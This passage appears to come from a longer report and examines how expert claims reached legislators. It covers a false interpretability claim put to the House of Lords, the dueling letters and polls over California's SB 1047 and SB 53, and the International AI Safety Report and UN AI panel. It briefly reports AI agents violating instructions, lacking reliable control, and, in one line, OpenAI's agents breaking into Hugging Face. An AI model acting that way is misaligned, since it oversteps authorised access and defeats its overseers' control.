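Two of the claim's backers reportedly admitted it was false. If Anyone Builds It quotes Carmack as saying that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". The site reports that Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true, but doesn't quote him. Hashim and Lovely also report Casado's retraction, and add that he still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline several months later. He and the firm didn't respond to their request for comment. Both accounts come from critics of the firm, but the evidence for Carmack's concession is stronger because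 it includes his own words.

None of this proves that the firm lied, because it may not have known that the statement was false. Carmack's explanation suggests carelessness, at least in his case. It also shows that a signature may be weak evidence that the signer checked a letter's claims. A reader who saw LeCun's and Carmack's names would reasonably have assumed that two people who know AI well had checked the technical claims, but Carmack says he hadn't.

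### A more charitable reading

The best defence of the firm is that it exaggerated real progress. Amodei recounts that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could make sense of a neural network's internals, and that by late 2023 researchers were beginning to do so. Casper thinks Anthropic deserves some of the blame because its publicity gave outsiders the impression that the problem was nearly solved. Others replied that Anthropic had always said there was a long way to go, and Casper largely accepted this.

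The firm wrote that researchers had "resolved" the issue, and it concluded that the integrity of open models was now assured. An investor who had read only the headlines might well have believed that the field had made a breakthrough, but a partial advance wouldn't support the firm's conclusion, since the part of a model that nobody can read might be the part that matters.

Anyone can inspect an open model's weights, but publishing those billions of numbers doesn't reveal the logic behind an answer. The firm had defined the black box as hidden logic, so its claim also fails if the firm meant that open models are transparent because people can inspect them.

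The firm could have made the better argument that open models help outsiders work on the black box problem. Transluce could study the Llama model because Meta had published its weights, and academics elsewhere depend on open models in the same way. A legislator could find this argument persuasive, but it only works if the problem is still unsolved.

Opacity alone also does not justify a policy against open models. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe enough. Regulators could similarly rely on tests of an AI model's behaviour. The claim helped the firm by making such tests look less necessary.

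### How the Lords handled the evidence

The Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry in July 2023 with a public call for written evidence that ran until September, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking* reports that the committee gathered views from 41 experts and held roundtables. Three staff members worked on the inquiry.

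The committee decides which submissions to accept and publish, but publishing a submission doesn't mean the committee has checked or endorsed its contents. Deliberately misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament, but that is hard to prove, and the rule doesn't cover honest mistakes. The main check on a written claim is therefore that members may hear another witness contradict it.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a session on open and closed models held on 8 November 2023, days after the letter to Biden. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, who argued for openness, said that developers train models to appear safe, but the guard rails quickly break in use "and we do not know why". John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, doubted that openness helps if a model is too complex to understand, and said he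 did not want to look at two billion "neuron weightings that will not tell me anything".

Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing firm Holistic AI gave an example from facial recognition. Academics had found racial and gender bias in openly available software, but nobody had fixed the bias and people were still using the software. So letting outsiders inspect a system doesn't ensure its integrity, even when they find the fault.

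Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, also asked whether the arguments for closed and open models were "entirely self-serving". Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, replied that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of industry, including her.

Scepticism about motives doesn't show whether a technical claim is true, but the committee could easily have checked this one. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where Nanda works, gave evidence at a later session, and a member could have asked him whether researchers can now explain why a model gives the answers it does. A clerk could also have emailed the investor to ask which advancements it meant, then asked a few interpretability researchers whether those had solved the problem, which would have taken a day or two. Such a check works well for a claim that a problem is solved,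 because the people working on the problem know whether they are still working on it, but it would be much less useful for a forecast.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) did not adopt the firm's conclusion in its February report. It recommended a nuanced approach to open models because they help competition but could also spread dangerous capabilities. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Peers would have had less reason to ask for those tests if they had believed that researchers could already read a model's reasoning.

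However, rejecting a policy doesn't correct the factual claim behind it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there is no known attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government. Casado had reportedly disowned the claim months before the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), but he did so on social media, where a peer reading the inquiry's evidence would have been unlikely to see it.

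## Rival expert letters over California's AI safety bill

In the summer of 2024, eminent AI researchers wrote to California's legislators for and against the same bill, and both sides claimed that science supported them. This was harder to resolve than Andreessen Horowitz's claim to the House of Lords, which the Lords could have checked with a few emails. The two sides in California argued more about what the bill would do to research and open models than about how dangerous AI is.

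### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which its academic supporters said was more than any existing model had used. Developers would have had to test whether these models could enable severe harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

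A developer would have been liable for damage only if it had failed to take reasonable care and one of its largest models had caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million of damage or some equally grave harm. The harm also had to be one that a search engine or a weaker model could not have enabled just as well.

### Who wrote, and what they claimed

The best-known letter in favour came from Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they described themselves as "some of the experts who understand these systems most". The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* has 81 signatories, 37 of them PhD students. About 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a statement of support, according to Axios' *Employees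 at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Hinton signed both letters and the statement.

The most influential opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. She published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) in Fortune on 6 August, and Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine nine days later. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, quotes a statement against the bill by faculty, postdocs and students from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed another letter, according to LAist. An *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill had 228 entries by mid-September.

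| Text | On the risk from AI | On the effects of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Catastrophic risks are "probable and significant enough" to need safety tests, and some could emerge within years | Light-touch, and will not drive start-ups away |
| Academics in favour | Mass harm from future AI is a real risk, though signatories differ on which dangers matter most | Makes developers take more care, including over open releases |
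| Company staff | The most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" | Tests and safeguards are feasible |
| Li | No estimate of catastrophic risk; the bill ignores bias and deepfakes | Deters developers, devastates open source and cripples academic research |
| University researchers against | Forecasting AI risk is "unscientific" | Chills open releases, to the detriment of research |
| Veto letter | No claim | Stifles open-source AI, investment and small businesses |

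None of the opposing texts in the table claims that catastrophe is unlikely. The university researchers came closest, but calling a forecast unscientific means that the risk is unknown, not that it is small. Some signatories of the veto letter went further in their comments. Rohan Tandon, a manager at a software company, thought truly general AI was unlikely within 100 years, and another signatory urged Newsom to ignore "doomsayers who have no evidence". Most commenters wrote about innovation, open source or companies leaving the state.

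The supporters made a weak joint claim about risk. The 81 academics acknowledged "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", which is unusually candid for an open letter.

AI researchers were well placed to settle one disagreement in the letters, over whether anyone can reliably test a model for dangerous abilities. The company staff called such testing feasible, while the university opponents doubted the science of "capability" assessment. The 81 academics replied that developers had already promised governments at a summit in Seoul to assess their models for severe risks. That promise shows that companies think testing is worth attempting, but not that the tests would catch a dangerous model. A committee could have held a hearing on how reliable such tests are, with examples of tests that had worked and tests that had failed.

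### What would happen to open models

Li objected mainly to the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if someone could delete it later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the academics' letter, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply once an open model had left its developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise describes amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Li's description of the bill was wrong on this point, or at least out of date.

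Her claim about universities was also weaker than it sounded. She wrote that the bill would deal a "death knell to academic AI", but acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. The bill would cover them only if public investment grew enormously. She also argued that students need to study companies' open models and would suffer if companies stopped releasing them.

That argument still applies to the amended bill. Meta could publish a model without having to recall it later, but might still be sued if somebody used the model to attack a power grid. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, warned in his comment on the veto letter that large companies would find releasing open weights "far too risky".

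The bill's academic supporters partly agreed. They wrote that liability "might cause AI developers to think more carefully about releasing models", and that this "would not be a bad thing", since nobody can take back an open model. Both sides therefore expected the bill to discourage some open releases, but they disagreed about how many, and about whether that was a drawback of the law or part of its purpose. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, thought losing open models would also hurt safety research.

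Predicting how Meta's lawyers would respond to a new liability rule takes expertise in companies and courts rather than computer science, and so does settling the argument about "reasonable care". The academics in favour called this standard flexible because it would change as safety methods improved. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a comment on the veto letter that the standard would discourage such change, because each company would copy everyone else's methods to protect itself in court. Chilson's prediction is specific enough for lawyers to test against other industries with similar rules, but his comment appeared among dozens saying that the bill would kill innovation.

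### Who stood to gain

Li had founded an AI start-up worth a billion dollars and backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's leading opponents, but her Fortune article didn't mention the company. Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that a letter from members of Congress and a statement by Nancy Pelosi both cited the article prominently, also without mentioning the company. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Eight members of Congress had asked Newsom for a veto (Fortune, 2024), so the article reached him partly through politicians who presented Li only as a scholar.

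A legislator who knew about the investment would have had more reason to check what Li wrote about the kill switch.

The veto letter gave more information about its signatories' affiliations. Most listed an employer, including three who worked for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm. But LeCun signed as a professor at New York University while he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. The list is also a poor guide to researchers' views. Only nine of the 228 entries belong to professors, and most of the rest belong to founders, investors and engineers. Several people appear twice, and nine entries come from six people at one start-up, Kindo.

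On the other side, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. An earlier article in Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, financed the centre, and that its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk praised the bill, and xAI's head of legal signed the company staff's statement. A commenter on the veto letter alleged that supporters had "set up their own companies to benefit" from the law, presumably by selling safety services, but named no supporter or company. Without those names, a legislator could only have followed up by asking Hendrycks and the other sponsors what they owned.

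Some of the people who signed the letter supporting the bill had an interest in keeping quiet because their employers opposed it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports one count in which 37 of 113 signatories worked for such companies: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. But three people who gave Meta as their employer, not counting LeCun, also signed the veto letter, so either side could just as easily claim the support of Meta's staff.

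### How pollsters got opposite answers

Both sides also claimed public support, each citing a poll. The pro-regulation AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found in July that 59% of Californians supported the bill. In August the Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey by the polling firm Bold Decision in which only 28% supported it.

| Poll, 2024 | People asked | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
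| Bold Decision, August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with a critic of the bill, September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |

Support differs by 31 percentage points between the first two polls, though they were only a month apart. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' arguments about fearmongering, red tape and harm to small developers.

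In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), Bold Decision gave respondents no argument for the bill. They read that it would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small start-ups could have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The question did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm, or the $100 million threshold that excluded nearly all start-ups. Just before it, respondents had read that "experts estimate" AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, well over half as many as the state already had, but the survey did not name the experts.

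A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill gave a fair assessment of the question, telling The American Prospect that it was "really badly biased" and that it was surprising opposition had reached only 46%.

AIPI's July question was more balanced, but its wording still favoured the bill, since few people would defend a company that took no precautions against catastrophe. AIPI responded to such criticism by writing its September question with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation who was then at the Mercatus Center and later joined OpenAI. The question, printed in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, mentions audits, a new state board and lawsuits, and gives the case for open-source AI before the case for the bill. Support was 62%. Like Bold Decision's August poll, this one sampled likely voters, so the choice of respondents doesn't explain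 the low figure in August. Agreeing the wording with an opponent is a simple safeguard, and legislators should trust the September result most.

Even so, few respondents could have had settled views about a technical bill. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill as described and 22% were unsure, but when asked whether their representatives should vote for it, only 47% said yes and 38% were unsure. The bill's sponsors later listed "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Answering a survey doesn't make someone a member of a coalition, and the sponsors didn't name the poll or give its question.

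### The veto

Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted much of what the supporters had said about risk. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve.

He objected to the bill's method. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, so he thought it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also applied the same strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" about where AI capabilities were heading.

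Li had also called the threshold arbitrary, but Newsom's message doesn't mention open-source AI, which was her main concern. His reasoning could support a law that covers more developers, including small ones, which the founders who wrote to him would have liked even less. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He also called it "patently absurd" to imply that a bill crafted by some of the leading minds in AI had no empirical basis. But leading experts can choose a threshold without evidence for it, and neither side's letters had offered much evidence.

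### From letters to a working group

Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Critics could therefore object to a specific passage while the group could still change it, whereas a petition can't be changed once it has gone to the governor.

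The group did not draw evenly from the two camps. Of the 23 authors named in the report's citation, two, Li and Gonzalez, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and none had signed the academics' letter in favour, which had 81 signatories. Many of the other authors had taken no public side in the letters, and Dawn Song later signed the July 2026 pacing letter. Still, there were some grounds for expecting the group to protect the bill's opponents.

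In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" rather than leaving the companies alone. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds that can adapt as the technology changes as parts of this approach. MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) adds whistleblower protections.

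These recommendations did not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. Disclosure and incident reports produce evidence, which is useful both to people who expect it to be alarming and to those who expect it to be reassuring. The California State Assembly's analysis of the next bill quoted an international assessment led by Bengio on a similar problem: acting on thin evidence may be pointless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

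The report, like other jointly written texts, doesn't show how much its authors disagreed beforehand, but a legislator can follow its reasoning and compare the draft with the final version.

### What SB 53 kept

Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report for his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Following the report's advice on transparency, adverse events and whistleblowers, the law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its most extensive requirements apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which addresses some of the concern about start-ups. Wiener's office described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

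SB 53 left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047. It contains no shutdown mandate and doesn't make developers liable for catastrophic harm as the earlier bill would have. A company that publishes an open model has to disclose more about it, but doesn't face the lawsuit Jain and Gonzalez feared.

Some of the agreement behind SB 53 had existed all along. Li wrote in her article that she was "not anti-AI governance", and the signers of the veto letter said they supported thoughtful regulation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had hardly mentioned the whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. This doesn't show that the companies supported the protections, but it suggests that they objected more to other parts of the bill. This agreement was hard to see in the letters to Newsom because each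 asked him for a single decision on the whole bill. A letter that went through the bill section by section would have shown him which parts were in dispute.

But most of the progress probably came from asking an easier question, because researchers who disagree about whether Meta should pay for an attack carried out with its model can still agree that Meta should publish its safety plan. The working group didn't resolve the dispute over liability, and there is no sign that Li or Bengio changed their minds about SB 1047.

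Critics also softened towards another 2025 bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which proposed voluntary testing of AI models. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig endorsed it in *The Merits of SB 813*, a letter published by Fathom, a non-profit that co-sponsored the bill. *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a Politico item reproduced by McNerney's office, says that less far-reaching proposals were winning support from opponents of the previous year's bill. This supports the view that a modest request may have mattered more than the working group's deliberations.

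The working group still gave a governor who had rejected one bill a published case for signing another, and California got a law that the letters alone had not produced. But the experts now agree only on disclosure. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called for something much stronger. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they urged AI companies to hold back the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent checks that every company is complying.

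## Scientific assessments written for governments

California's working group wrote its report for one governor, but two larger panels now review the evidence on AI for dozens of governments. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that July.

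An assessment report is usually better evidence than an open letter, because readers can check its references. Its authors also weigh studies against each other, unlike the researchers who counted climate papers. But each report is a single text that a large group agreed to publish. The value of that agreement depends on who chose the group, who made the final decisions and what happened to objections.

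### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio recalls that 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN backed the idea there. He became the report's chair that month. The IPCC inspired the report's design.

The EU, the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the participating countries nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio's team recruits the writers, most of whom are academics. Senior advisers and outside reviewers also comment on drafts. The 2025 edition had 96 contributors in all, and the 2026 edition had more than 100.

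A government can object to a passage through its nominee but can't veto it, because the writers have full discretion over the content. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) in May 2024, assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the chair. This arrangement stops diplomats from editing the science, but it gives the chair a lot of influence over which objections to accept.

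Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report usually describes the range of opinion. The 2025 edition says that some experts find it implausible that humans will lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A legislator can learn from this that sceptics exist and roughly what they think, which no signed statement would tell her. But she can't learn how many experts hold each view, because "some" could mean three contributors or fifty.

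### A range instead of a forecast

The 2026 edition describes three plausible paths for AI progress through 2030, without giving a central estimate or assigning probabilities. Progress could slow down or plateau, perhaps because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at about its current rate. Or it could accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

Unlike a median, the range shows a legislator the disagreement and what it depends on. She can ask grid operators whether they will be able to power the planned data centres, and ask AI companies how much of their research AI already does. Their answers should change how seriously she takes one end of the range.

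A forecast that AI capabilities in 2030 will fall somewhere between a plateau and a sharp acceleration is almost impossible to prove wrong, because the range covers nearly any outcome. A legislator would also plan differently for a 2% chance of acceleration than for a 40% chance, and the range doesn't help her decide which to plan for.

Bengio's defence, given to reporters at the launch of the UN panel's report, is that governments should look for policies that work in every plausible scenario, according to an automatic UN transcript. Compulsory incident reports would fit, since they would impose little burden if AI stops improving and give early warning if it improves quickly. He was less neutral about the scenarios. He said that some researchers think AI has already reached a plateau but "there is no evidence for that", though he added that companies could still stop making progress next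 month.

Separating experts' views on AI progress from their views on its effects can reveal more than a range of forecasts does. The UN panel cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters predicted US productivity growth. Their median forecast for 2030 was about 1.2% a year, or 1.9% to 2.0% if they assumed rapid AI progress. Most of the disagreement was about how the economy would absorb the same AI progress. At the launch of the panel's report, Bengio said that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of how AI will develop, but the report contains evidence that this is not the main reason.

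### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's job is to review the evidence every year without telling governments what to do.

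Governments restricted the panel's subject in advance, although they don't edit its text. The resolution confines the panel to non-military matters, so its report doesn't cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Legislators therefore can't infer from the lack of discussion of AI weapons that the experts consider the risk low.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. The United Nations record shows that 117 member states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

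The US, which had asked for the recorded vote, argued that the panel goes beyond the UN's mandate, according to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* on the news aggregator Particle.news. Particle.news also reports that Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. The panel hadn't written anything yet, so neither country was disputing a scientific finding, and two of the 40 members are American. But a member of Congress who dislikes the panel's report can point out that the US voted against appointing the people who wrote it.

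Members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the report lists them by country, not employer, so a reader would have to look up that Silvio Savarese, for example, has led AI research at the software company Salesforce. The report does name its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

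### What the 40 members agreed on

The panel first met in March 2026 and held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. Three of its findings bear directly on catastrophic risk:

- "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel adds that cases of agents doing so are accumulating.
- "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."
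- The mismatch between "rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management methods may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

According to the transcript, the panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the result was "the minimum we all agree on". The National instead reported her as saying that the panel had required a "broad scientific consensus" before including a finding.

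In its disclaimer, the panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point, so Ressa's "all" is too strong. The National's phrase "scientific consensus" is also misleading, because readers will take it to mean the view of AI researchers in general, whom the panel didn't poll. The panel also didn't publish a rule for how many members had to agree, or a list of the findings that some of them disputed, so readers can't tell a passage that ten of the 40 members rejected from one that they all supported.

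Parts of the report are also hard to accept as a minimum. The panel's list of possible AI trajectories does not include a plateau. It starts with early AI agents and ends, in the long term, with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". The only obstacles it mentions there are shortages of energy and good data. Bengio told reporters that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about AI's future, but the International AI Safety Report conveys that uncertainty much better.

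The co-chairs also insisted that they make no recommendations. Yet the panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and called a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. Both may be good ideas, but the second is a UN body suggesting that the UN do more, which is unlikely to reassure a government that already thinks the UN is overreaching.

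### From "no scientific guarantees" to catastrophe

The finding about guarantees is only that nobody can be certain AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, will obey instructions. An agent that deletes a file it was told to keep, for example, has violated an instruction.

In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, extended the report's point about disobedience to catastrophic harm. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause such harm as it becomes more capable. Reuters attributed this warning to the panel, opening its story with the statement that there are "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". The Straits Times ran the story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

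The headline still had some basis, because the panel had written separately that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But the panel didn't define "catastrophic", and its examples of misuse ranged from fraud to biotechnology. Saying that there is no guarantee is also a weak claim. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, and people still drive over it. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, Bengio's sentence is compatible with very different estimates of the risk.

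A second story, dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, followed the report more closely, repeating the finding about agents almost word for word, but had a more alarming headline. The phrase "too high" comes from Ressa's comment in the press release, not from the panel's findings. Evidence alone can't show that a risk is too high, because that also depends on how much risk people will accept. The Standard ran another Reuters story on the report under the headline *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, which is a fairer summary.

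### The comparison with the climate panel

Reporters compared the UN panel with the IPCC, but the IPCC works differently from both AI panels.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | An elected scientific bureau, mostly from government nominees | The chair's team | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| What governments can change | The summary, line by line | Nothing directly; their nominees comment | Nothing in the text, but they set its scope |
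| How confidence is expressed | Defined terms | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Gap between latest evidence and publication | About six months (2021 physical science report) | Under two months (2025 edition) | About one month |

IPCC scientists write the long chapters, and then government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse changes that misstate the evidence. Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over these summaries as a reason for giving governments no role in the UN panel's text. His concern is reasonable, since a country that exports oil has an incentive to soften a sentence about oil. But the approval process also makes it hard for governments that took part to claim that they never accepted the summary, whereas the US government has not accepted any part of the UN panel's report.

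The IPCC also defines its terms. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "high confidence" reflects the amount of evidence and how far experts agree on it. The UN panel's "may" could mean almost any probability. Labels like the IPCC's would help legislators tell the panel's well-supported findings from its guesses. However, the panel might have to label its sentence about catastrophic outcomes "low confidence", because the evidence is thin and experts disagree. Opponents of regulation would probably quote that as if it meant "unlikely".

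The AI panels use newer evidence than the IPCC, but less of it has been peer reviewed. IPCC reports rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, and the last two on physical science came out eight years apart, in 2013 and 2021. The UN panel cites many papers that haven't been peer reviewed, as well as companies' accounts of their own products. Its box on dangerous hacking abilities relies largely on what Anthropic published about its Mythos model. Anthropic may well be right, but it benefits if its model looks powerful, and few outsiders could check its claims because it limited access to a select group.

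### Bengio's role in both panels

Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other. He is also a campaigner who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the call to prohibit superintelligence, and who backed SB 1047. A critic could reasonably suspect that the two panels' reports reflect his worries.

Bengio campaigns openly. He told reporters that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the UN, and argued that the panel keeps evidence apart from preferences because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". The panel's structure also limits his influence, since its 40 members elected both co-chairs and jointly control the text. He has more power over the International AI Safety Report, but people who don't share his outlook also worked on it. One was Dietterich, a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, who had refused to fill in the AI Impacts survey because he found its questions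 slanted towards doom.

These safeguards make it less likely that either report is just Bengio's opinion, but they don't make the reports independent of each other. At least four other members of the UN panel contributed to the 2025 edition: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition at least seven times, including for some of its main claims about safety testing and governance. If a witness tells a committee that two international panels have reached the same conclusion, the committee should check whether the second panel was citing the first.

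### What consensus drafting leaves out

Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning that members had to drop their more alarming claims to reach agreement. She thereby conceded the objection that consensus drafting removes extreme possibilities, which may be the ones a legislator most needs to hear about. But bargaining towards the centre should also remove the views of members who think the danger is exaggerated. Without a record of what the panel cut, outsiders cannot tell whether the full range of opinion was more alarming than the report or only wider.

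The IPCC faced this problem in 2007, when it projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists had no agreed way to estimate it. The report stated the omission, but people who quoted the range often didn't. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The AI panels could likewise include an extreme outcome without agreeing that it is likely, as long as they label it clearly.

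Consensus can also remove content unrelated to probability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who build them. He argues that avoiding politics in this way is itself political, because governments may copy the definition into policies that hold nobody responsible. He may be making too much of one definition. Elsewhere in the report, the panel blames harm on "design and deployment decisions", as he acknowledges, and complains that AI companies set their own safety thresholds. But legislators do copy definitions into laws, so his warning is worth remembering when they draft one.

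### Keeping up with the technology

The 2025 International AI Safety Report was completed in early December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note about these results before publication. His team has since tried to keep the report current with shorter updates, two of which came out in late 2025.

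The UN panel plans thematic briefs for the same purpose. Ressa said the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, and that May already felt "like a while ago".

The preliminary report shows signs of haste. In the main text, the panel writes that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary, which is the part busy legislators will read, gives the figure as "over 60%" and the starting date as 1945, and omits that the figure is for the US. The main text presents the 1.2% productivity forecast as AI's contribution, while a footnote gives it as overall productivity growth. These errors are small and don't affect the findings about control, but outside reviewers might have caught them. The panel says consultation with external experts will follow the preliminary report.

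### Whether legislators have used the reports

The clearest example of a legislature using either text is the California Assembly's analysis of the bill that became SB 53. The analysis quoted Bengio's international assessment on whether to act on limited evidence or wait for more. The UN panel adopted the same argument, which it calls the "evidence dilemma".

Treating the passage as expert authority is odd, since any legislator could work out its reasoning without an expert. Supporters of a law can also use it to stress the danger of waiting, while opponents can use it to stress the danger of acting on thin evidence. Ressa mentioned both dangers at the launch, but Guterres had already told governments "do not wait".

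No similar example is known for the report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which came out only a few months ago. The panel wrote it mainly for governments, and The National reports that it went to all 193 member states before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly in June, many of the questions were about the concentration of power and the gap between countries that can build advanced AI and those that can't. The panel says its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

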